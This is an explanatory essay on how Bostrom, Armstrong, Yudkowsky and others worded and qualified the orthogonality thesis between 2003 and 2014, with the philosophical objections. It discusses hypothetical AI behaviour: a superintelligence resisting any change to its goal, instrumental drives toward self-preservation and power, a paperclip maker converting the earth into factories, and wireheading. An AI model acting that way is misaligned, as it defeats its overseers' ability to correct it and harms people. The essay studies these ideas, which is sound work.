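# How the orthogonality thesis was worded and qualified, 2003–2014

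## What the thesis claims and the terms needed to read it

The orthogonality thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI), that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If so, a machine might outdo every human scientist and strategist and still devote all of that ability to making paperclips. The standard wording comes from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

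The thesis answers an older question about whether a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to want the right things because it is intelligent. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, began a draft he posted in 2012, *General purpose intelligence*, with the hopeful answer that an AI so smart would work out the right morality "and everything will be fine". He wanted people who believe this to argue for it instead of assuming it. The published version, *General Purpose Intelligence* (Armstrong 2013), cites Kornai and Waser, who did argue for it. Kornai built on the moral philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of other agents. Waser held that certain moralities attract any AI that starts out under a few mild constraints.

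If the thesis holds, intelligence alone does not ensure good goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) concludes that good goals will not emerge by themselves as a system gets smarter, so its designers have to put them there. The thesis allows for a brilliant machine devoted to human welfare as well as a brilliant paperclip maker, so it does not predict that intelligent machines will be hostile. In *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the safety of smarter-than-human AI, inferred from the thesis that people can build a friendly AI, though only with a lot of work.

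### Goals, intelligence and motives

A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's deliberately odd examples are counting the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island, and calculating the decimals of pi forever. An instrumental goal is what an agent pursues because it helps with something else, as when a traveller buys a ticket to reach Paris. In Armstrong's example, someone with a gun to their head may put great effort into filing papers or walking dogs, but their final goal is only to avoid being shot. The threat changes what they do but not how intelligent they are.

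The orthogonality thesis concerns only final goals. Bostrom paired it with the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue similar means, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. Christian Tarsney discusses power as one such means in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Even if every clever agent would seek knowledge or allies, that would not be a counterexample to the orthogonality thesis, because agents can seek the same means for opposite purposes.

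It is less clear when a machine has a goal at all. Armstrong uses an informal test: an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, if it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals. The test works well enough for identifying goals in general, but it cannot by itself distinguish final goals from instrumental ones, because a machine that always makes ice cream might be doing so to earn money.

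Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A chess program that finds a forced mate has this skill within chess, whether or not chess is worth playing. Armstrong would have preferred the word "efficiency", and he repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015) describes intelligence as a very general ability to solve problems and achieve goals across different domains.

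*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Its list of fields included "general wisdom", which can mislead readers of the later texts, because in everyday speech a wise person does not devote a whole life to paperclips. If "intelligence" includes wisdom of that kind, the thesis is false by definition. Restricting the word to skill at planning keeps the question open, but it also makes the thesis look obvious to some readers, as Armstrong concedes. The narrower meaning may also be less clear than it looks, since skill at planning could be hard to separate from the particular results an agent plans for.

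Decision theorists often represent an agent's goals with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. A paperclip maker's utility function might give an outcome with ten paperclips the number 10. The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o stands for each possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. Suppose that plan X has an 80% chance of producing 100 paperclips and plan Y a 50% chance of producing 40 trees, and that either plan produces nothing if it fails. A machine whose utility is the number of paperclips scores X at 80 and Y at 0, while one whose utility is the number of trees scores X at 0 and Y at 20. The two machines use the same probabilities and arithmetic but choose different plans.

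In an agent built this way, U specifies the goal, and the agent's skill lies in estimating P and searching through the available actions. An engineer could replace U and leave the rest alone, so for such machines the thesis is close to trivial, as Armstrong says. But he adds that neural networks and human beings do not have a separate utility function, so the formula cannot settle the general case. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects more sharply that classical decision theory assumes from the outset that knowledge and values are separate, whereas what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. This is a fair warning against treating the formula as evidence about minds, but it has less force against Bostrom, whose claim covers artificial agents that need not have evolved.

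Two views from moral philosophy also come up throughout the debate. The Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, is the view that beliefs cannot move an agent to act without some desire. Someone who believes that a dripping tap wastes water will not fix it unless they want to save water, or want something else that fixing it would bring. Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. A realist can hold that slavery was wrong even in a society where everyone approved of it.

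One argument that intelligence leads to goodness assumes that a clever enough machine would discover the moral facts, which requires that there are some, and that its new beliefs would then move it to act, which the Humean theory rules out. So the thesis looks safest to someone who accepts Hume or rejects moral realism. Bostrom argued that it could hold even if Hume was wrong and the realists were right. Armstrong left realism aside and asked which motivations people could actually code into an AI. He took this to be a mainly empirical question, and he did not think experiments could currently resolve the philosophers' dispute.

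### Two senses of "orthogonal"

Orthogonal lines meet at right angles. On a graph with perpendicular axes, one coordinate can change while the other stays fixed. Bostrom asks the reader to picture intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, with each point representing a possible agent. The thesis is that almost every combination of intelligence and final goals is possible. Moving from one point to another on this graph means choosing a different agent. Armstrong expressly declined to argue that a single agent could gain intelligence while keeping the same goals.

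A statistician may take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Statisticians can treat two variables as vectors, which are at right angles when their covariance (a measure of how far the variables rise and fall together) is zero. On this reading, the thesis is about how goals are distributed among agents of different intelligence, rather than about which pairings of intelligence and goals could exist.

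These claims are different, and neither implies the other. A person with any amount of schooling could have almost any income, yet schooling and income are strongly correlated in the population. Conversely, the coordinates of points spaced evenly around a circle have zero correlation, although no points lie off the circle. If most intelligent machines turned out to be benevolent because their builders wanted them to be, the statistical claim would be false but the geometrical one would be unaffected.

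Bostrom's graph is best taken as an illustration, because the goals on its vertical axis have no natural order. Levels of intelligence run at least roughly from low to high, but counting sand does not come before or after curing disease. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "correlation" therefore has no clear meaning until someone picks a scale for goals, such as how closely a goal agrees with one particular moral theory.

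The same post includes two small polls on how people understand the thesis. In one, 14 of 16 respondents took it to imply no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and final goals. In the other, worded differently, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. Neither result is a reliable measurement, because some respondents to the first poll may have understood "no relationship" as "no strict logical implication", and a comment beneath the second probably discouraged people from choosing the statistical answer. Still, the statistical reading evidently comes naturally to some people who know the term.

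Armstrong's opening slightly blurs the two senses of "orthogonal". He glosses the word as "varying independently of each other, to some extent" and lists famous scientists of very different character, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton. The list can show that high intelligence has occurred with quite different characters, which is the kind of fact the geometrical sense requires, but a few hand-picked examples cannot show that intelligence and character are uncorrelated.

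### Five points on which wordings differ

Anyone who states the thesis has to decide which agents, levels of intelligence and goals it covers, what it means by "could", and which exceptions it allows. Two versions can sound alike but differ on several of these points.

Bostrom's thesis is about possible agents, including ones nobody will ever build. Yudkowsky likewise wrote of a vast space of mind designs. Armstrong began with agents that could exist in theory and then turned to those that humans could build. Narrowing the class of agents makes the claim stronger, because the thesis is that the class contains at least one agent for each pairing of intelligence and goal, and a smaller class has fewer candidates.

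Bostrom applies the thesis to more or less every level of intelligence, whereas Armstrong defends it only for high intelligence. Armstrong gives up little by this. He reasons that one can always make an agent less intelligent, so only the existence of very capable agents is in doubt.

The range of goals is harder to pin down because Bostrom and Yudkowsky both qualify it. Bostrom writes "more or less any final goal" and Yudkowsky writes "almost any set of preferences". One impossible goal would refute a claim about all goals, but not a claim about almost all of them. It is unclear how many impossible goals would refute the weaker claim. There are infinitely many goals, so counting the exceptions won't settle this, and a reader has to ask whether the impossible goals are ones that matter.

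"Could" can be meant in stronger or weaker senses. A solid gold ball a mile wide is logically possible, but nobody has enough gold to make one. Similarly, an agent might be logically possible but beyond anyone's power to build, buildable only with enormous effort, or easy to build but unlikely ever to appear. The possibility, buildability, difficulty and likelihood claims correspond to these differences.

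*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes strong and weak versions of the thesis by the role of the agent's environment. In the strong version, more or less any intelligence level is compatible with more or less any final goal in every environment. In the weak version, more or less every such pair is compatible in at least one environment. A world in which powerful neighbours destroy every clever paperclip maker they detect would count against the strong version but not the weak one, since the paperclip maker could exist in a different environment.

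Writers differ in whether they spell out exceptions to the thesis. Bostrom uses "more or less" twice in his statement of it, and *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* takes the repetition as a sign that he meant the thesis as a guide to what is typically possible, not as an infallible rule. He does mention some constraints in the surrounding text. Armstrong writes that the thesis is false if taken literally, since an agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long. He therefore included his exceptions in the statement itself.

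### The texts

The primary texts run from Bostrom's remarks of 2003 to his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

| Year | Author | Text | Kind of publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2003 | Bostrom | *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* | Paper in an edited volume |
| 2012 | Bostrom | *The Superintelligent Will* | Journal article |
| 2012 | Armstrong | *General purpose intelligence* (draft) | Post on the discussion site LessWrong |
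| 2013 | Yudkowsky | *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* | Post on the blog of MIRI |
| 2013 | Armstrong | *General Purpose Intelligence* | Journal article |
| 2014 | Bostrom | *Superintelligence* | Book |

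## Remarks before the thesis had a name, and how the name appeared, 2003–2012

Bostrom wrote about intelligent machines with strange goals nine years before he published the orthogonality thesis. His paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists eight ways in which superintelligence would differ from earlier technologies. For instance, it may be the last invention people ever need to make, and it would be easy to copy. The seventh item, which gets one short paragraph, is that "artificial intellects need not have humanlike motives".

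He supports it with two examples. Humans are rarely willing slaves, he says, but he sees nothing implausible in a superintelligence whose highest goal is to serve humanity, or one particular person, with no desire to rebel. It also seems "perfectly possible" to him for a superintelligence to have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as it can, and to resist any attempt to change it.

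These examples are enough for his purpose. Someone who thinks that every superintelligence must have humanlike motives is wrong if even one possible superintelligence lacks them. But they are not enough for the orthogonality thesis, as the two claims have different forms:

- The 2003 claim: there is a possible agent that is superintelligent and has the goal of making paperclips.
- The later thesis: for almost every level of intelligence and almost every goal, there is a possible agent with that level and that goal.

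The second claim implies the first, unless paperclips are among the exceptions, but the first does not imply the second, because one example does not show that something is true in almost every case.

Bostrom probably had more than two goals in mind, since he introduces paperclips with "such as". But he does not say how many different goals are possible for a superintelligence, or whether any are impossible. He defines superintelligence but not intelligence, and he makes no claim about the goals of less capable machines. He had little need for such precision in what he called a "cartoonish sketch" of a few ideas. He was arguing against the habit of imagining machines as people, which he considered "a most fecund source of misconceptions".

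His definition of superintelligence includes general wisdom, so the paperclip maker should be far wiser than any of us. But the definition covers "practically every field", so a superintelligence might fall short in one or two, perhaps including wisdom. Taken at face value, though, the example makes a stronger claim than the later thesis, which does not require wisdom.

Bostrom also describes how a well-meaning team might create a paperclip maker by making a big mistake in designing its goal system. The machine turns first the earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. This story goes a little beyond a possibility claim, since it implies that people could build such a machine by accident. He adds that it would be up to the designers to specify a superintelligence's original motivations. But he does not argue that they could give it any goal they liked, which the buildability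 claim requires.

### Moral knowledge and moral motivation

In the same paper, Bostrom writes that a superintelligence could do ethics better than human thinkers, "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". If moral questions have correct answers that one can reach by reasoning and weighing evidence, a machine that reasons better will get more of them right. Because of the condition, Bostrom doesn't have to decide whether such answers exist, and someone who thinks morality is only a matter of taste can still accept the sentence.

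Bostrom suggests that people could use a machine with a better understanding of ethics as an adviser. If they were unsure how to evaluate some outcome, they could ask it to estimate how they would have evaluated it after long and careful thought, with better memories and more intelligence. They could also ask it what they really meant by a badly worded request. But he does not infer that a machine that understands ethics better will behave better, and he immediately warns that people still cannot be complacent about choosing its top goal, which he considers "of the utmost importance".

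Bostrom's warning already assumes that an agent can know what is right without being moved to do it. If any machine that knew what was right would do it, its builders could give it almost any starting goal that left it willing to study ethics, and wait. The starting goal would then hardly matter, but Bostrom thinks it matters enormously.

Bostrom's paperclip maker could have excellent moral knowledge. It might even find that knowledge useful, because people are likely to resist plans they consider wrong. But learning that a plan is wrong would not change how many paperclips the plan produces. A historian can similarly know the rules of medieval chivalry without feeling bound by them, although the historian does not believe the rules are binding, whereas the machine is supposed to know that certain acts really are wrong. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong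 without being at least slightly moved to avoid it. Bostrom did not answer them in the 2003 paper and took up views of this kind only in 2012.

Bostrom argues in 2003 that a superintelligence would not deliberately give up its top goal. If an agent wants X, and expects that turning itself into an agent that wants Y would make X less likely, it has a reason not to change. Suppose a paperclip maker expects to make a million paperclips if it stays as it is and a thousand if it devotes itself to medicine. It judges the change by its current goal, so it compares only the numbers of paperclips and gives no weight to the patients it would cure.

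He limits this argument to agents with a definite goal structure and a clearly identified top goal. Humans have competing drives and ideals and may have no top goal, so he accepts that the reasoning need not apply to them. A machine like us in this respect might therefore change its goals as it learned about ethics. That would not refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, not how long they last. A superintelligence that wanted only paperclips and later changed its goal would still be an example of such a combination.

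### Partial statements, 2006–2011

Yudkowsky sent a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* to several mailing lists on 4 June 2006 (Yudkowsky, 2006, *Two draft papers*). The paper is usually dated 2008, when, according to his website (Yudkowsky, 2008), it came out in a book on global catastrophic risks.

Yudkowsky (2006), in a version from August of that year, describes what he calls the fallacy of the giant cheesecake. Someone reasons that more intelligent minds can make larger cheesecakes, that a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, and that the future will therefore be full of giant cheesecakes. The conclusion does not follow unless the superintelligence wants to make them. Yudkowsky finds the same gap in the argument that AI will wipe out humanity because it could, and in the argument that AI will save millions of lives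 because it could develop new medicines.

This is a criticism of an inference, and it is weaker than the orthogonality thesis. Someone could agree with Yudkowsky about the cheesecakes and still hold, for other reasons, that every superintelligence would end up with the same goals.

Yudkowsky also considers an argument of that sort, using the covers of old science fiction magazines, which sometimes showed a giant insect-like alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. If someone objected that such an alien would be attracted to other giant insects, the illustrator might reply that it would soon notice how much nicer soft skin is than an exoskeleton and re-engineer itself to prefer soft skin. Yudkowsky answers that an alien that likes exoskeletons would not want to make this change.

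Someone who predicts that a clever machine will notice how much better kindness is than paperclips makes the illustrator's mistake if they are projecting their own preferences onto the machine. A moral realist could reply that the superiority of kindness, unlike the appeal of soft skin, is a fact that an intelligent machine should be able to discover. The dispute would then be about whether the discovery would move the machine to act, which the alien example does not settle.

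Yudkowsky was less sure that capability and motive are separate than the later thesis might suggest. He called the division "a useful slice but an anthropomorphic one". People describe each other by what they can do and what they want, but other systems may not divide so neatly. He therefore introduced the broader idea of an optimization process, a system that hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. Natural selection is one, although it has no mind. When a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city he does not know, he cannot predict the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. Anyone who knows the target of an optimization process can likewise predict the outcome without understanding how the process works.

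In the same chapter he urges readers to resist the temptation "to spread quantifiers over all possible minds". This warning counts more against opponents of the orthogonality thesis than against the thesis itself. The claim that every superintelligence would be benevolent attributes a goal to all minds of that kind. The thesis is also very general, but it generalises about levels of intelligence and goals, and requires only that some possible mind has each pairing.

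By 2010, the philosophical literature on superintelligence had also connected the question to an older disagreement between Hume and Immanuel Kant. On Hume's view, a perfectly rational being could value anything, whereas on Kant's view, some values are more rational than others and a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right, and if greater intelligence makes an agent more rational, machines might become more moral as they became more intelligent. Their builders would then have less control over the machines' values, but might also need less control.

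Both steps of the Kantian argument are open to doubt. Kant's kind of rationality may include moral commitments from the start, in which case a machine could become very good at planning without becoming rational in his sense. And even if intelligence did limit which goals an agent could have, the limits need not favour morality. They might rule out only contradictory goals and still permit the goal of making paperclips. So rejecting Hume's view is not enough to show that intelligent machines would be good.

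A draft handbook chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, comes closer to a general claim. They think people are mistaken to ask whether AIs will be good or evil, as if AIs were a species with a fixed character. The term "AI" covers a vast range of designs, presumably much wider than the range of human minds, so they propose asking in reply, "Exactly which AI design are you talking about?" The reply assumes that knowing a machine is intelligent does not tell us whether it is good. But a wide range of designs does not guarantee a wide range of goals, just as bridges come in many designs but all carry people across something.

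Bostrom and Yudkowsky also respond to the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who held that intelligence is inherently impossible to control because intelligent entities easily get around barriers. They argue that even if an AI can rewrite its own code however it likes, it does not follow that it must want to become hostile. Their example is Gandhi, who did not want to kill people and so would not knowingly have taken a pill that made him want to. They think most self-modifying minds will likely keep their goals stable in the same way, and cite Steve Omohundro's work on "basic AI drives", tendencies that he expected in many kinds of goal-directed systems.

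This is Bostrom's 2003 argument, but he applied it only to machines with a clear top goal, while the 2011 draft applies it to "most" self-modifying minds. The draft adds that AI based on Bayesian probability seems more likely to keep predictable goals than AI that comes from evolutionary programming, though it calls this controversial. If that is right, how hard it is to build a machine that keeps a chosen goal depends partly on the type of machine, and anyone who argues that it is hard would have to take this into account.

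"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" treats stable goals as only partly good. If Archimedes had built a lasting artificial mind with a fixed version of ancient Greece's moral code, it might still approve of slavery. The paper therefore asks how people could build an AI that becomes more ethical than its makers. This would be much easier if moral improvement came automatically with intelligence, since Archimedes would only have had to make his machine clever enough. The problem assumes, as in 2003, that intelligence and goodness are separate, but the paper does not state this as a thesis.

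### How the name appeared

Neither Bostrom's 2003 paper nor his 2011 draft with Yudkowsky contains the word "orthogonality". The name appears in two LessWrong posts by Armstrong. The first, *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, is a short request for arguments. It must predate the second, his draft *General purpose intelligence*, because the draft repeats the question about chess computers and the hungry from the comments on the first post. Armstrong posted the draft in or shortly after May 2012, judging by a web page in its bibliography that he retrieved that month.

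In the draft, Armstrong attributes the thesis to "Bostrom, 2011", which his bibliography identifies as *The Superintelligent Will*, then forthcoming and published in 2012. He quotes its definition in full, so the standard wording was in Bostrom's manuscript before the article appeared. There is no sign of the name in any text older than that manuscript, although an earlier talk or mailing-list message could contain it.

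Armstrong writes in the request for arguments that Bostrom "defined" the thesis, and in the draft that Bostrom "formalised" it. "Formalised" fits the history better, since the texts from 2003 onwards already contain much of the idea, but not a general statement of it.

In *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, Armstrong explains the thesis as the principle that motivation and intelligence are "essentially unrelated". He adds that superintelligences can have "nearly any type of motivation", or at least nearly any motivation based on a utility function. The first phrase suggests the statistical reading of the thesis, while the second is a claim about what is possible.

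The hedge about utility functions makes the claim easier to defend, since the thesis is nearly trivial for machines with a separate utility function. It is less obvious that every kind of motivation fits this model. For example, someone may want to be loyal to a friend without having a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome.

The table compares this wording with the earlier statements on the five points from the previous section.

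| Text | Agents | Intelligence | Goals | Sense of "could" | Exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom, 2003 | Artificial superintelligences | Far above human | Two examples: service and paperclips | "Perfectly possible" | None stated |
| Yudkowsky, 2006 draft | Minds and optimization processes in general | Mostly above human | No range stated | Ability does not imply motive | None stated |
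| Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011 draft | AI designs, including self-modifying ones | No range stated | Good or evil, without a fuller range | A clever AI need not want to become hostile | "Most" minds keep stable goals |
| *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis* | Superintelligences | Far above human | Nearly any | "Can have" | Perhaps goals not based on utility functions |

Only the last of these says anything about how wide the range of goals is, and none of them covers every level of intelligence.

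The comments on *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis* show how easily people could argue past each other about the new thesis. A user called cousin_it suggested avoiding the word "intelligence" and imagining a machine that examines every available action and picks the one that leads to the most paperclips. Someone who objects that such a machine is not truly intelligent is arguing about a word, and the objection does not make the machine any less dangerous.

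Another user, Dmytry, doubted that a machine would pursue real paperclips, because a computer checks whether it has reached its goal using something inside itself, such as a stored value. It could succeed by altering that value or feeding itself false input, without making a single paperclip. AI researchers call this wireheading. Cousin_it replied by describing a machine that thinks first, outputs a single action and then halts. Its goal is a condition on a formal description of the world, so tampering with its own memory would not count as a solution.

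Dmytry said the issue was whether a paperclip maker was at all likely to appear without an immense amount of work by its designers; he did not claim that one was impossible. Cousin_it was defending the claim that one was possible, while Dmytry was attacking something closer to a claim about how difficult or likely it was, so both could have been right. Cousin_it eventually left because the discussion did not seem to be improving anyone's understanding.

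Armstrong wanted two published papers that he could refer people to when they assumed that a smart AI would be good. Bostrom's paper, which a journal had already accepted, pointed out that the thesis is compatible with many philosophical positions that seem to contradict it. Armstrong hoped to write the other, which would give positive arguments for the thesis. He asked his readers to imagine persuading "a conservative philosopher who's caught a bad case of moral realism".

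In his draft, Armstrong credits Bostrom with showing that the thesis does not depend on Hume's theory of motivation, and says that he will argue for the thesis directly. Showing that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong answers critics who say it depends on a mistaken theory, but it gives no reason to believe the thesis. On Armstrong's account, then, *The Superintelligent Will* was not meant to prove the thesis.

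## Bostrom's 2012 statement and its defence against philosophical objections

*The Superintelligent Will* appeared in the journal *Minds and Machines* in May 2012. In it, Bostrom put forward the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis, and by his own account argued for them only briefly. His defence of the orthogonality thesis takes up about two pages.

Bostrom begins by trying to broaden the reader's idea of what a mind can be like. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different personalities, but their brains had nearly the same structure, and he counts them as close neighbours in the space of all possible minds. Evolution would have given an intelligent alien some concerns that we could guess at, such as food, injury or offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these at all.

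Bostrom states the thesis in two sentences. The first calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". The second says that an agent could, "in principle", combine "more or less any level of intelligence" with "more or less any final goal".

### The wording, phrase by phrase

"Possible agents" is Bostrom's broadest description. The abstract refers to "possible artificial intellects", and just before the thesis he says that each point on his graph represents a "logically possible artificial agent". The difference matters little because the thesis needs only one example of each pairing of intelligence level and final goal, so artificial minds would be enough even if no human being could devote a whole life to counting sand. Logical possibility is also easy to satisfy, since it requires only that the description of the agent does not contradict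 itself.

"Freely vary" suggests that nothing ties intelligence and goals together. The second sentence is only about which pairings could exist. Bostrom joins the two sentences with "in other words", but the first is stronger. It lacks the qualifier "more or less", so it allows no exceptions, and it also seems to rule out a strong tendency for certain goals to go with certain levels of intelligence. If nearly every workable design for a superintelligence produced a benevolent one, and rare designs produced superintelligences with every other goal, the second sentence would be true and the first would be misleading.

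The philosopher John Danaher noticed part of this problem in a blog post, *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012). He thought the thesis would be uninteresting if "orthogonal" only meant "at right angles", so he took it to mean that the two properties can vary independently. On his reading, intelligence can change without the agent's goals *necessarily* changing. This is closer to the second sentence, because it still allows goals to tend to change with intelligence. Bostrom's defence also supports only the second sentence, so it is fairer to judge him by that one.

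Bostrom applies "more or less any" separately to levels of intelligence and to goals. The few exceptions he mentions, such as an urgent desire to be stupid, do not quite fit this wording. A stupid agent can have that desire and a clever agent can have other desires, so the exception is only the combination of high intelligence with that desire. "Almost every pairing" would have been more exact.

The phrase also leaves open what kind of exception is allowed. Someone who thinks that every superintelligence must be moral could accept the wording by treating all immoral superintelligences as exceptions. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, assume that Bostrom meant to allow only paradoxical cases, such as goals that involve becoming less intelligent, and not ethical limits of this sort. They are surely right, since Bostrom adds that goals as bizarre as making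 paperclips are possible "even (indeed especially)" for extremely intelligent agents.

Bostrom's "in principle" distinguishes what could exist from what would be easy to make, and he repeats this distinction in a footnote. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* replaces the phrase with "in theory" and omits "more or less" when it restates the thesis. It says that the thesis makes an "absolute separation" of intelligence and values, and concludes that stories about paperclip makers are "highly unrealistic". But Bostrom's separation is not absolute, and an unrealistic agent can still be possible in principle. The criticism is stronger against anyone who uses the thesis to predict what goals actual machines will have.

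### Why "intelligence" and not "rationality"

Bostrom avoids saying that any goal could go with any level of rationality, because some philosophers use "rationality" for a "normatively thicker" concept than he wants. Calling someone rational in this thicker sense partly means approving of what they want. In a second blog post, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), Danaher gives the example of a person whose great desire is to count all the blades of grass in the world. A philosopher might call this person irrational, but an economist typically would not, as long as the person's preferences were orderly and they acted on them. Bostrom's concept is closer to the economist's, but it also requires great skill at getting what one wants.

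Bostrom's own example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines a man who cares in the ordinary way about his future pleasures and pains, except those that will happen on a Tuesday. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone. But beforehand he would always choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on another day. He has no theory about Tuesdays that would explain this.

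Parfit considers the man's preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, since his argument requires only that the man is not necessarily unintelligent. The man might predict exactly how much an operation next Tuesday will hurt, find the best surgeon in the country and negotiate an excellent price. If full rationality also requires some sensitivity to "objective reason", he may lack it, but he can still plan as well as anyone.

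Judging whether he plans well is harder than it looks. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post responding to the philosopher Sharon Street, discusses a reading on which the man's preferences change at midnight. He then regrets the operation he scheduled, and his earlier and later selves effectively work against each other. A clinic could make money from this. On Monday, he has an appointment for a slightly painful procedure on Wednesday, and he pays £10 to exchange it for an agonising one on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning, he pays another £10 to change it back. He has lost £20 and has the appointment he started with.

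But a man with good foresight would anticipate this and refuse the first exchange, or insist on a Tuesday appointment that he could not cancel. So he can plan well on each day, although Monday's plans conflict with Tuesday's. Bostrom makes a similar point later in the paper about agents whose beliefs break the rules of probability. A clever bookmaker could offer such an agent a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but an agent that does not expect to meet one may have little reason to correct its beliefs.

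In his 2012 post, Danaher accuses Bostrom of playing "a dubious definitional game". He thinks that if Parfit's example works at all, it works because someone really skilled at prediction and planning could not remain indifferent to future Tuesdays. For instance, the indifference might conflict with the man's other desires or with his belief that he will still exist next week.

If Danaher is right, the example counts against the thesis even on Bostrom's definition of intelligence. But he does not identify a mistake that the man has to make. The man already knows that he will exist on Tuesday and be in pain. He does not care, and it is unclear how a more accurate prediction would make him care. Danaher himself says that he has no idea whether a superintelligence could have this preference, and he suspects that nobody will know until someone creates one.

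### The argument from motivating beliefs

Another objection accepts Bostrom's definition of intelligence and concerns what intelligent agents come to believe:

1. A sufficiently intelligent agent will acquire certain beliefs, such as beliefs about what is morally right.
2. These beliefs necessarily motivate any agent that has them.
3. This motivation settles at least some of the agent's final goals.
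4. Therefore, sufficient intelligence settles at least some of an agent's final goals.

Bostrom states the first two premises and leaves the third implicit. The argument needs the third because a weak inclination to do the right thing might not change the behaviour of a machine that strongly wanted paperclips. In Danaher's 2012 version, the beliefs are accurate moral beliefs, which forbid some goals, permit others and require others. He admits that this could be wrong, because the moral truth might be that everything is permitted. In his 2014 post, he adds that the objection is particularly powerful when combined with moral realism, because there would then be moral facts for an intelligent machine to discover.

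Hume's theory of motivation contradicts the second premise. The entry *desire and motivation* in PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, explains the idea behind the theory in terms of "direction of fit". The function of a belief is to match the world, while the function of a desire is to make the world match it. A thermometer that shows 15 degrees in a 20-degree room is wrong, but a thermostat set to 20 degrees in a 15-degree room is not, because its setting is the temperature the heating has to bring the room to. On Hume's view, the belief that poisoning people is wrong is like the thermometer reading, and it doesn't motivate an agent who has no relevant desire, such as a desire not to do wrong.

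Defending the thesis with Hume's theory requires defending the theory too, and many philosophers reject it. Some believe in "besires", mental states that function as both beliefs and desires. Even if Hume's theory is true, it does not establish the thesis, because it does not imply that every desire is compatible with every level of intelligence. Perhaps no mind could learn much without being curious for its own sake. Every very intelligent agent would then have curiosity among its final goals, even though no belief had produced that goal. Bostrom claims only that Hume's theory would support the thesis by undercutting one possible objection.

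He then gives three ways in which the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong.

An agent might have moral beliefs that motivate it and also a standing desire that outweighs them. If a machine's belief that a factory will poison a town gives it a desire of strength 5 not to build the factory, and its desire for paperclips has strength 500, it will build the factory. This reply accepts that intelligence brings motivating moral beliefs, but denies that the motivation determines the agent's goals.

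Danaher doubts that such a desire is possible. In 2012, he argued that if moral beliefs motivate at all, they probably do so very strongly, because a moral belief is supposed to give the agent a decisive reason to act. In 2014, he expected a staunch moral realist to reject Bostrom's reply on these grounds. But a smoker can believe that she has a decisive reason to stop and still light another cigarette. To answer Bostrom, the realist would have to show that a highly intelligent agent could not fail in this way.

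The reply has another problem, which neither of them mentions. Bostrom began with an AI whose "sole fundamental goal" was something like counting sand. If moral beliefs necessarily motivate, and the machine has them, then it has a motive besides counting sand. It would choose the kinder of two plans that let it count equally many grains. So an overriding desire can explain how a superintelligence might act almost entirely for the sake of counting sand, but not how it might care about nothing else.

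One reply is to deny the first premise, on the grounds that arbitrarily high intelligence might not require an agent to have the motivating beliefs in question. Danaher first wondered what Bostrom could mean by intelligence, since an agent that plans well surely needs accurate beliefs about the world.

Danaher was more sympathetic in 2014. He noted that Bostrom counts an agent as intelligent if it gets what it wants, which it might be able to do without true beliefs. He compared this with the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that evolution need not produce minds that form true beliefs, because false beliefs could also help an animal survive. Danaher acknowledged that many philosophers dispute Plantinga's argument, and that the people who build AIs would presumably want them to have true beliefs. But he also saw that Bostrom needs only the claim that high intelligence does not guarantee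 true beliefs in the domains we might like, and he found this harder to refute.

The reply looks even stronger if we separate beliefs about morality from beliefs about what people think is moral. A machine that predicts farmers will resist if it takes their land needs to believe that the farmers consider this wrong, but it doesn't need to believe that taking the land is wrong. It could be right about physics, engineering and human psychology without having any moral beliefs of its own.

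This assumes that moral facts are useless for prediction. Some moral realists disagree and hold, for example, that the injustice of slavery helps explain why people rebelled against it. If they are right, a machine with no moral beliefs would miss some causes of human behaviour. It might compensate by tracking suffering, coercion and resentment instead, but anyone who uses this reply has to argue that it could.

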